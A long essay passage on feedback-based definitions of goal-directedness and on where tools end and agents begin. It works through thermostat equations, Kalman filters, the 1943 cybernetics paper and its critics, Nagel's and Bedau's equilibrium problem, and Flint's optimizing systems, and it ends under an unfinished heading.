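# Feedback-based definitions of goal-directedness and the line between tools and agents

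## Control loops, predictors and the question to be tested

On a feedback-based definition of goal-directedness, a system has a goal when signals about the results of its behaviour correct what it does next. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, but devices that use feedback are much older. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on their history, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock kept its supply vessel at a constant level, much as the float and valve in a toilet tank do now. In 1788 James Watt invented a governor that reduced the steam to an engine when it ran too fast. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) took a new step in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by tying purpose itself to control by the margin of error from a goal.

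A household thermostat fits that description, since it acts on the room and corrects the temperature when it drifts. A route planner such as Google Maps, the example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, doesn't seem to fit, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In debates about artificial intelligence, a *tool* is a system like this, which computes and displays information and leaves any action to its user. An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have.

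Does a feedback loop determine whether a system has a goal? If so, an engineer could tell from a wiring diagram whether a system pursues goals or only informs people who do. If not, a system might pursue a goal without any visible loop, or have many loops and no goal.

### A heated room in numbers

Engineers divide a control loop into standard parts, and a heated house has all of them. The *controlled variable* is the room temperature. A *sensor*, the thermometer, measures it. The *reference value*, or setpoint, is the temperature set on the dial. A *comparator* subtracts the measurement from the reference value to get the error. The *actuator*, here the furnace, can change the controlled variable. A *disturbance*, such as a cold night or an open window, is an outside influence that would change the controlled variable if the controller did nothing.

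The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes how real thermostats usually work. The furnace comes on when the room falls slightly below the setpoint and goes off when the room rises slightly above it, so the temperature cycles around the setpoint. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the error is easier to calculate with.

Let *O* be the outside temperature in degrees Celsius, and let *u* be the warming that the heater supplies, also in degrees. The room settles at

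T = O + u.

The controller sets the heating by the rule

u = k(r − T),

where *r* is the reference value and *k*, the gain, is the amount of heating for each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives T = O + kr − kT, and so

T = (O + kr) / (1 + k).

With r = 20, k = 9 and an outside temperature of 0, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 degrees, with the heater supplying 18 degrees of warming. If the outside temperature then rose to 10 and the heater's output stayed the same, the room would warm to 28. But the error shrinks as the room warms past 18, so the heater supplies less warming, and the room settles at 190/10, or 19 degrees. The error is then 1 and the heater supplies 9 degrees of warming. A disturbance of 10 degrees has therefore changed the room's temperature by 1 degree.

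If the sensor is then disconnected and the heating fixed at 20, the system becomes an *open loop*. In the words of IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems*, the heater now applies "a predetermined input without observing the result". When it is 0 degrees outside, the room stays at exactly 20, which is closer to the target than the controller came, but when it is 10 degrees outside, the room stays at 30. The open loop does very well when the outside temperature matches the one assumed in the setting, and any difference changes the room temperature by the same amount.

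The arrangement with the sensor connected is a *closed loop*, because the results of the output return as input and affect later output. It is also *negative feedback*, because the gap between the room's temperature and the reference value causes changes that shrink the gap. If the sign were reversed, so that a hot room led to more heating, the loop would push the temperature to an extreme, much as sound builds up when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

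The factor 1/(1 + k) also applies to systems other than rooms. Boyd's *Feedback control systems* gives the example of a plate on an electric heater. When the surroundings cool by five degrees Fahrenheit, the plate ends up five degrees too cold in open loop and 0.45 degrees too cold with a feedback gain of 10. In the textbook chapter's example, a one per cent slope slows a car by 5 miles per hour with a fixed throttle, and feedback cuts the effect of the slope by a factor of 101. Designers can't raise the gain indefinitely, because real systems respond with a delay and too strong a correction can make them unstable.

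Two features of the closed loop bear on what sort of goal it could have. First, the controller needs no information about the disturbance. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a cruise control cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a trailer. It only needs to sense speed. Second, a controller holds steady the quantity it senses, which may not be the one its owner had in mind. Suppose the thermometer in the example reads two degrees too high. With 0 degrees outside, the room now settles at 16.2 degrees instead of 18, while the reading rises only from 18 to 18.2. The textbook chapter describes a more dangerous case, in which a supervisor at a nitroglycerin factory found that a new worker, told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees, was holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

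### What a predictor does with an error

A *predictor* is a system whose output is an estimate of some fact or event, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the length of a drive, or the next word in a sentence. A predictor can compute the same error signal as a thermostat, but it uses the error to correct its estimates, whereas a thermostat uses it to change the room's temperature. Suppose a thermometer reads 18 and a machine has the number 20 in its memory. If the machine is a thermostat, 20 is the reference value, and the machine runs the furnace to bring the room closer to 20. If the machine is a forecasting program, 20 was its forecast for the room, and it lowers its next forecast towards 18 without affecting the room.

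The Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for estimating the state of a process from noisy measurements, makes this precise. At each step the filter projects its estimate forward, computes what the next measurement should be, and compares that with the measurement that arrives. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, call the difference the residual. The update is

new estimate = projected estimate + K × (measurement − predicted measurement).

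If the projected temperature is 20, the thermometer reads 18 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 19. The filter computes the K that minimizes the expected squared error, so a precise instrument moves the estimate more than a noisy one.

Welch and Bishop describe the Kalman filter as "a form of feedback control", and like a controller, it repeats a comparison, a gain and a correction at every step. So an error signal alone doesn't distinguish a predictor from a controller. They differ in what their outputs affect. In one of Welch and Bishop's examples, the filter estimates a constant voltage. A better estimate leaves a smaller error, but the voltage would be the same without the filter. In the heated room, the controller's output affects both the error and the temperature.

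That holds only in the normal case, where a prediction doesn't affect what it predicts. Drivers who read a forecast of heavy traffic and act on it can change the traffic, and then the forecast's error could shrink because the forecast was revised or because the traffic changed.

### Where a loop can close

Feedback can reach a system at different times, which the phrase "the feedback loop" obscures. Results can return while the system runs, when someone refits it, or when someone decides whether to keep it.

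In a *run-time loop*, the results of one output shape the next while the system is in use. In cruise control, for example, the throttle opens, the car speeds up, the speedometer registers the change, and the throttle eases back, all within seconds and without changing the controller.

A *retraining loop* forms when someone refits a system, or the system refits itself, to data that its earlier outputs helped to produce. According to the textbook chapter, some newer thermostats use a motion detector to learn from a household's habits what temperature to aim for. If one has learned to warm the living room at six, the family may gather there at six because it is warm. The detector records them, and the next round of learning confirms the schedule. Refitting alone doesn't create such a loop. A meteorologist may refit a rainfall model to new measurements every year, but the model's forecasts didn't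 affect how much rain fell.

In a *selection loop*, people keep or drop versions of a system according to the results of deploying them. A company might give each half of its customers a different version of a route planner, then withdraw the version that loses more customers. Neither version needs to measure customer loyalty or change during the trial. But the company keeps the surviving version because of the effects of its outputs, and after fifty such trials the planner could be very good at keeping customers even though nobody wrote that aim into it.

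The three do not always occur together. A planner may be open loop at run time, displaying an answer and receiving no report of what followed, even though a selection loop shaped how it answers. Counting that history as part of the system can change whether the system qualifies as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents by how they adapt to changes in the effects of their actions. A finished thermostat does not meet this definition, because it won't adapt if someone changes how the heater works. The thermostat together with its creation process does, because its designers would probably have built it differently had they known of the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards. The training process adapts, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

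### Three tests for a boundary

A definition of goal-directedness should first get the clear cases right. A person driving to the airport has a goal, while a rock rolling down a hill and a printed timetable do not. A working thermostat can't serve as a clear case because its status is disputed, but a broken one is more helpful. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider a faulty thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, whatever its input. One could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20, just as one could say that the rock's goal is to roll downhill. A definition that accepts both descriptions no longer separates systems with goals from systems without them.

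The boundary should also depend on facts about the system, not on what an observer finds convenient. Some writers would reject this demand. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribes to a simple thermostat the goal that the room should be OK, while granting that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without such talk. For McCarthy, an ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair a machine. If the wires to the furnace have been cut, McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help whoever comes to fix it. That is a fair reason for a repairer to talk this way, but a repairer with a full circuit diagram would have less need to, even though the thermostat is the same.

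Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that any judgment about a system's agency depends on prior decisions about where the system's boundary lies, which variables determine whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and what counts as adaptation. They call these decisions a reference frame and regard the choice among frames as arbitrary. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) contains a similar argument, in which observers choose the system's variables so that a goal emerges.

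This dependence on a frame may be less damaging than it sounds. The speed of a car also depends on a frame, but once the frame is fixed, the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Physics has exact rules for moving from one frame to another, though, while Abel and colleagues leave even a formal definition of an agent's frame to later work. A reasonable version of the test allows a definition to require a choice of boundary and variables, provided that whoever applies it states the choice openly and doesn't make it to get a particular verdict. The verdict must also follow from how the system works.

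Finally, the boundary should track what people care about, which is whether the system will steer outcomes. A definition could be objective and still fail to do this. For example, "contains negative feedback" covers the telephone amplifiers that Harold Black designed at Bell Laboratories in 1927, which used feedback to keep their amplification constant as their vacuum tubes aged. People deciding whether to trust a machine with a power grid are not worried about such amplifiers. They want to know which outcomes the machine can change, and by how much. A thermostat can change the temperature of one house, within the range its furnace can cover. People also want to know whether the machine would find another route to an outcome if they blocked the first.

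## The 1943 definition of purpose as error correction, and its critics

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow came to their definition of purpose through an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine meant to compute from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to volunteer. Wiener spent the next few years working on the predictor. According to Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), the project's success depended partly on what sort of enemy pilot Wiener imagined.

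Julian Bigelow, an engineer and pilot, joined Wiener's project in January 1941. He pointed out that a pilot under fire has few choices, because a violent turn can break up the aircraft. The remaining movements were limited enough to predict statistically. Bigelow built a simulator in which people used a sluggish joystick to chase one spot of light with another, and a visiting supervisor called the predictor's one-second forecasts uncanny. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to extend this idea from guns to animals and people.

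### How the classification works

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with what they call the behaviouristic approach, in which an observer examines an object's output and how it depends on input, but not how the object works inside. Output means any change the object produces in its surroundings. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, which is so broad that they have to subdivide it.

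"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition where the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They call all other active behaviour purposeless, or random. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the idea with the example of someone who decides to drink a glass of water. The person selects a result, the glass at the mouth, and the muscles follow without separate commands. They argue that the purpose of a voluntary act is therefore a physiological fact and not a matter of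 arbitrary interpretation. The argument is odd in a behaviouristic paper because it relies on what happens inside the person.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock is made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but hitting the target is not intrinsic to how it works, because anyone can fire it at random. They consider a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful because it steers itself to its target.

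Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour again by whether signals from the goal modify it along the way. They use "feedback" to mean only that an object's margin of error from a specific goal controls what it does, and they call such behaviour teleological. Engineers also use the word for any return of output energy to the input, as in an amplifier. The paper sets that use aside as positive feedback, although Black's telephone amplifiers used the negative kind. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological. A snake's strike at a frog is not, because it is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from eye to brain to muscle and change it. Nor is the behaviour of a machine that someone has aimed at a lamp but that cannot sense light.

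Feedback can also make behaviour worse. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal in the opposite direction, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, show no obvious disturbance at rest. But when such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further each time and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested from this resemblance that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their evidence is only an analogy between two oscillations, and the example is awkward for their definition. If negative feedback makes behaviour purposeful, the purpose should disappear when the feedback turns positive. But the patient still means to drink, and spilling the water counts as a failure only because of that purpose.

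The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus, apparently without extrapolating the source's path. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because smell gives it only spatial information. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that rats and dogs probably can't manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that people may be capable of quite high orders.

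### Purpose without feedback, and prediction only within it

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "[a]ll purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet they include the snake's strike in a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. These claims may be compatible, because they add in the next sentence that signals from the goal must direct an object "at some time" if it is to attain the goal. The snake received such a signal when it saw the frog, but none after it began to strike.

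That makes the paper consistent, but it uses the word "feedback" loosely, because looking at the frog before the strike gives no information about the strike's results. The machine aimed at a lamp is a harder case, because the person who aimed it received a signal from the lamp but the machine never does. So either the machine has no purpose, or the purpose belongs to the machine and the person together.

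If the snake's strike is purposeful, then the lack of a feedback loop at run time doesn't prove that a program that prints a complete plan once is a tool with no goal of its own. Feedback may have shaped the program earlier, as it shaped the strike. A snake that misses may aim better next time, and snakes that missed too often left fewer descendants.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also has a problem with prediction, which it classifies only as a subdivision of feedback behaviour. This fits a cat that is already pursuing a mouse, since prediction helps it pursue better. But in several of the paper's own examples, prediction is a substitute for feedback. Nobody can steer a stone after it leaves the hand, or an arrow after it leaves the bow, so feedback stops at release and the thrower has to predict. Anti-aircraft gunners needed a predictor for the same reason, since their shells could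 take twenty seconds to reach the target.

The 1943 definition also has no clear place for a system that only predicts. Suppose Wiener and Bigelow's machine has no gun, only a pointer that shows where it expects the plane to be. The pointer reaches a definite spatial correlation with the plane, and errors in earlier forecasts correct later ones. Read literally, the definition puts this machine in the same class as the homing torpedo, along with a weather service that revises its forecasts. A stricter reader might say that signals from the goal must guide an object to change something besides its own estimates. The machine would then have no purpose, and the only class left for it would be random behavior, which includes that of a roulette wheel.

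"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" comes closest to describing a tool in its remark about a gun, which serves its user's purpose and has none of its own. But the paper doesn't make tools a separate class, and a gun is an easy case because, unlike a predictor, it has no error signal.

### Taylor's objections and the replies

By 1950 Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had brought the 1943 paper a good deal of attention, and Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined its definitions one at a time. The paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950) points out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that, under this definition, a perfectly still object among moving ones is behaving. This alone is only a small problem, because the still object supplies no energy and so counts as passive.

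Taylor's argument about goals is stronger. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which an object has reached a definite correlation with something else. They never define "correlation", so Taylor gives it the ordinary meaning of some mutual relation. But whatever an object does, it ends up in some relation to other things. A clock that runs down, for example, stops at a definite moment with its hands at a definite angle. An observer may therefore interpret any active behaviour as purposeful, even the clock's, by treating the condition in which it ended as its goal. To exclude the clock, the observer must already know which final conditions are goals. Taylor suspected that, for machines, observers get that knowledge by tacitly bringing in human purposes. The definition would then either cover all active behaviour or depend on the purposes it was meant to explain.

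Taylor restates the requirement of negative feedback as the condition that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This excludes the clock that runs down, but it seems to include a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. The restatement also doesn't mention a goal. If it is accurate, the word "goal" adds nothing to the definition. If it leaves something out, the definition still needs a way to identify the goal.

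Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. Their best argument compares two cars, each following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. A human driver steers one, and mechanical sense organs and controls steer the other. They thought this would make no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour. If purpose is to be of any use in science, they argued, an observer must be able to recognize it in the act, whatever the actor is made of.

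The car example is a good answer to the objection about final conditions, because an observer can identify the car's goal before it stops. When the man dodges left, the car turns left, and when he runs behind a tree, the car goes around it. These corrections pick out one goal from the many conditions in which the chase could end, so if the car hit a wall, nobody would conclude that the wall was its goal.

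The example is a weaker answer to the charge of smuggling in human purposes, because it starts from a purpose that is already clear. A driver might want to kill the man, frighten him, or return a wallet he dropped, and all three could produce the same chase until the last few metres. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the circumstances, for example by having the man stop and wave. Repeating such tests could greatly narrow down the goal of a driver or a machine.

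Rosenblueth and Wiener had also criticized Taylor for not saying what purpose is. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepts the criticism and proposes that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires some future state of affairs, believes that acting in a certain way will bring it about, and acts in that way. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor adds that people infer each other's purposes from behaviour but don't need to observe their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. He also denies that the cybernetic thesis was new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published almost the same view in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

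Taylor's account easily explains the cerebellar patient, who wants to drink and fails. For machines, it mostly replaces the question of when they have purposes with the question of when they have desires and beliefs. We could judge that by how a machine behaves as conditions change, but Rosenblueth and Wiener already wanted to use that evidence. If the evidence is instead something like an inner feeling of wanting, a machine without that feeling could still chase the man down the road.

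### A search for something that does not exist

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised what became known as the difficulty of the missing goal-object. Suppose a man searches his flat for a passport that burned in a fire last week. His search is plainly purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that signals from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour at some time, but a passport that no longer exists can't send any, so on their definition the search has no purpose. Searches for things that never existed, such as the fountain of youth, raise the same difficulty. In *Teleology*, a book on the metaphysics of purpose, Tugby (2024) regards the wider problem of goals that a system never achieves as the most serious for the cybernetic analysis.

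An engineer can give a good answer to at least the literal objection. When a heated room is at 18 degrees, there is no 20-degree room to send signals to the thermostat. The controller holds the reference value of 20 degrees, and the sensor measures only the actual temperature. Similarly, the man needs some internal standard, such as having the passport in his hand, and a way of sensing that his hand is empty. The error persists because the passport is missing, so he keeps looking.

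However, this answer places the goal inside the system, where an observer following the behaviouristic rule may not look. If two men search the same drawers, one for a passport and the other for a letter that nobody ever wrote, an observer who only watches them might see no difference. The observer could look inside each man for his goal, but that means giving up the rule. Another way to tell them apart is to consider what each would do if a passport turned up in the next drawer, since only the man looking for it would stop.

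Tugby argues that facts like this one may depend on powers that are irreducibly directed at ends, in which case nobody can fully explain goals in mechanical terms. This is a serious metaphysical question, but an engineer doesn't need to answer it to test what a machine would do if the passport turned up. The engineer can put a passport in the drawer and observe the machine.

### Whether anyone can find the loop

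In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, Wimsatt (1970) observes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the 1943 paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while critics and defenders alike accepted feedback itself "on more or less intuitive grounds". Wimsatt doubts whether anyone can identify feedback without first choosing a description of the system.

The heated room shows how the doubt arises. A heater with no indoor thermometer can supply exactly as much warming as the thermostat did. Give it a thermometer on the outside wall and the rule

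u = k(r − O) / (1 + k),

which comes from putting T = O + u into the thermostat's own rule, u = k(r − T). With the same gain of 9 and setting of 20, this heater supplies 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and 9 degrees when it is 10 outside, just as the thermostat did. The two houses are equally warm in all weathers, and a log of outside temperature, heating and room temperature would be identical for both. One of them has a closed loop and the other has an open loop.

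Opening a window would reveal the difference between the two houses. If it is 0 degrees outside and the draught alone would cool a room by 5 degrees, the house with the thermostat cools only from 18 to 17.5, because its heater works harder. The other house cools to 13. Someone who can interfere with the houses can therefore find a real difference that someone who only reads the logs can't. But the experimenter must first decide what counts as the heater, what counts as the room, and which temperature to record.

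The choice of description matters even more when we consider time. The room's temperature at noon affects the heating a minute later, which affects the temperature a minute after that. Described moment by moment, the causes form a chain that never returns to its starting point. They form a loop only if the heater at noon and the heater a minute later count as the same part. That is uncontroversial for a heater, but less obvious for a government department whose staff keep changing, or for software that runs as thousands of short-lived copies, where the results of one copy's output may feed back to a different copy.

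### Where the target comes from

William Powers, an engineer who had worked on feedback theories of behaviour since the 1950s, wrote in 1978 that none of the arguments over inner purposes had settled the issue. He included the 1943 paper and several of his own arguments among these, and noted that all were qualitative.

Even if every loop were easy to find, critics could still object that feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not where the target came from or whose it is. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses this to distinguish a cruise control from a human driver. The person in the car sets the cruise control's reference value with a button. A passenger can only ask a driver to slow down, and the driver may ignore the request or even speed up to annoy the passenger. People's reference values seem to originate somewhere inside the brain.

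Some recent theorists of biology argue that whether a system is goal-directed depends on where its target comes from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A thermostat gets its function from a user or designer. It doesn't rebuild its thermometer, and a cold room doesn't threaten it. A cell makes its own parts, including those it uses for measurement and control, and these parts keep the cell going, so what counts as going wrong for the cell depends on what would destroy it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore tie goal-directedness to maintaining the organization that keeps a system viable. For them, an agent must also adjust its interactions with its environment in anticipation of possible futures.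 Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise ground the norms that make error possible in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, raises a related objection about AI assistants that doesn't require them to be alive. Ferreira grants that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour in relation to an active target, but not which of several possible targets should become active. Ferreira imagines an assistant that picks up a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first. But if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first, and the signals themselves don't determine the order.

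A defender of the feedback definition can reply that a system can have a goal without having chosen it. Tugby notes that the cybernetic account can accept that programmers give a homing missile its instructions and a crew launches it, and still hold that the missile is goal-directed because of how it behaves. Even Ferreira doesn't make the origin of a goal decide what form of agency a system has. In Ferreira's scheme, an agent on which nobody holds a revocable mandate counts as autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside.

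Powers had another answer, which was to stack the loops. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a hierarchy in which a higher loop sets the reference value for the loop below it. A driver who wants to reach the office by nine compares the expected arrival time with nine o'clock, and the error sets a target speed. A lower loop then uses the accelerator to hold the car to that speed. The target speed therefore comes from inside the driver and changes with the traffic. Engineers can build the same arrangement into a machine. The question of where the reference value comes from remains at the top of the stack, but it remains for people too, since nobody chose to be born needing food and warmth. The hierarchy is less help with Ferreira's assistant. A higher loop could switch between the warning and the school messages, but only if something had already settled how much each matters.

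Self-maintenance marks a real difference between cells and thermostats, but it is a poor guide to which systems will steer outcomes. A homing missile steers very well, even though it destroys itself when it succeeds. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves treat the source of a system's purpose as one of several diagnostic dimensions, not enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

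The origin of a target matters to anyone who may later want to change it. An operator who sets a machine's reference value from outside can reset it, as long as they still have access to the setting. If a higher feedback loop inside the machine sets the value, the machine may raise it again after the operator lowers it.

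## Reaching the same end despite disturbances

Since 1950, several writers have defined goal-directedness by how a system is observed to behave. In their view, a system is directed at an end if it reaches that end from many starting points and despite many disturbances, whatever mechanism is responsible. For example, an operator can lower a machine's setting and see it climb back without having to find a feedback loop inside the machine.

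Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out the two usual conditions. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if the system achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A hunting falcon meets both conditions because it can reach its prey from different starting positions and changes course when the prey moves. Neither condition requires a circuit, a desire or a designer, so a machine that came together by accident could meet them too.

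Gerd Sommerhoff defined the idea more exactly in the 1950 book *Analytical Biology* and called it *directive correlation*. In this definition, a response and a circumstance together determine whether an outcome occurs, and an earlier variable affects both. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if, over some range of the earlier variable, each value would produce a different response and a different circumstance that together lead to the outcome, while a response paired with the circumstance from another value would not.

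The open-loop heater with its thermometer on the outside wall is an example. A warm front changes both the outdoor temperature and the heating, and the room stays comfortable because the two match. Cold-day heating on a warm day would make it far too hot. The heating is directively correlated with the weather, but not with a draught from a window. Sommerhoff's definition also covers the snake's strike, which did not fit easily into the 1943 paper's account. The frog's position affects both where the frog will be a moment later and where the snake aims.

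### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if someone flicks it. A river is plastic and persistent too, in a way. Rain that falls almost anywhere in its catchment reaches the sea, and when a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over or finds another way round. A thermostat meets the same two conditions, but few people would put all three in one class. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the search for a condition that excludes the marble "the equilibrium problem".

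The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who published the best-known version of the account in 1961 and revised it in 1977, admitted that plasticity and persistence alone would cover nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. He therefore added a condition that Sommerhoff had also used. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Nagel's main example, also described in Suppes (1980), *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, is how the body keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Physics and chemistry would allow the kidneys to work fast or slowly whatever the muscles were doing, so the body's organization must make the two rates suit the state of the blood.

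The condition is meant to exclude marbles, pendulums and falling stones. In a shallow bowl with radius of curvature *R*, a marble of mass *m* at a distance *x* from the centre experiences a restoring force of about *mgx/R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The force and the displacement therefore can't vary independently. A river fails the condition for the same reason, because the slope under the water determines which way gravity pulls it. A room with a thermostat meets the condition, because the furnace could be on or off when the room is at 18 degrees, and only the thermostat's wiring connects the furnace to the temperature. So far the condition classifies these systems as Nagel wanted.

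It is hard to say which variables must be independent, though, and Bedau gives counterexamples to most of the possible readings. If the rule is that at least two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing. If the rule requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces excludes every pendulum, but it also excludes most working control systems, since their corrections match the disturbances.

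Nagel's final version allows for this by ignoring any balance the system itself brings about. When Watt's governor is disconnected from the steam engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, so the linkage creates the correlation between them. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, the forces no longer balance, so the intact bowl must have balanced them.

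That is a good objection to Nagel's wording, but the two breakdowns differ. Someone can still run the disconnected engine and turn the governor by hand, each at any speed. When the bowl shatters, no restoring force remains to combine with anything. Unlike the bowl, the engine has a part that transmits information about its speed and can be disconnected from the part that supplies power.

Nagel's condition also depends on what scientists know. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel counts variables as independent when no known law of nature determinately connects them. A system could therefore stop counting as goal-directed because scientists discovered a new law, even if the system itself hadn't changed. Nagel knew of precedents, such as the view among physicists before Newton that falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural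 places. In 1961 he left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

Bedau concludes that no count of variables or measure of complexity will solve the problem, because the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would move exactly as before. This may be right about the ordinary meaning of "purpose", but it doesn't help anyone predict what a machine will do, since by Bedau's own account the benefit doesn't change how the system behaves.

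### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020, by contrast, the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that includes the marble. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, and Flint doesn't assume that anyone can tell the two apart.

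Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x* = 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves a small distance downhill. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, the estimates run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, and settle at 1.414. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 0.5 during the run, the next values are 0.675, 0.883 and 1.099, and the program eventually reaches the same answer. Most software can't recover like this. A web server, for example, will probably crash or return the wrong page if someone overwrites an important variable.

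Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can store, which is too broad for this function. Even for a few lines of code, someone has to work out where the basin ends. A starting estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, which is also a square root of two. But at 0 the slope is zero and the program stays there, and from 10 its steps overshoot further and further.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, but a weak one. It returns to the bottom if someone changes its position or speed, but not if someone builds a barrier across the slope or reshapes the ball into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system withstands many more kinds of change. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since one wrong bit in its memory could disable it and a reversed sign in its code could make it carry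 the ball to the highest point instead.

Flint compares optimizing systems by three measures. *Robustness* is the variety and severity of disturbances the system can undergo and still end up in the same place. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. The robot and its ball divide easily, but a tree doesn't, because no separate part of it makes the rest grow. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target without making it less effective at reaching its target. Changing a few memory cells would do this to the robot, but generally no microscopic change to a valley will make the ball roll somewhere else.

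The marble, the river and the thermostat all qualify under this definition, and they differ mostly in robustness. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of the problem, also accepts simple systems that settle into one state as optimizers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

However, the class of optimizing systems doesn't match the line between tools and agents. The square-root program qualifies, although it changes nothing except the memory of one computer. A program that solved x² = 2 by algebra in one step would display the same answer but would not qualify, because it has no series of estimates to disturb. Flint excludes a face recogniser for a similar reason. Its feed-forward neural network computes a name from a photograph in a single pass. Many photographs of one person may lead to the same name, but if someone overwrites the name, nothing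 in the network restores it. The procedure that trained the network, however, worked much like the square-root program if it repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to reduce its errors.

The definition also depends on which configurations someone decides to count. A program that only sets a thousand memory cells to zero, repeatedly, has an enormous basin and a single target, so it would count as a powerful optimizer if judged by the size of its basin.

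### Excluding the marble but not the plant

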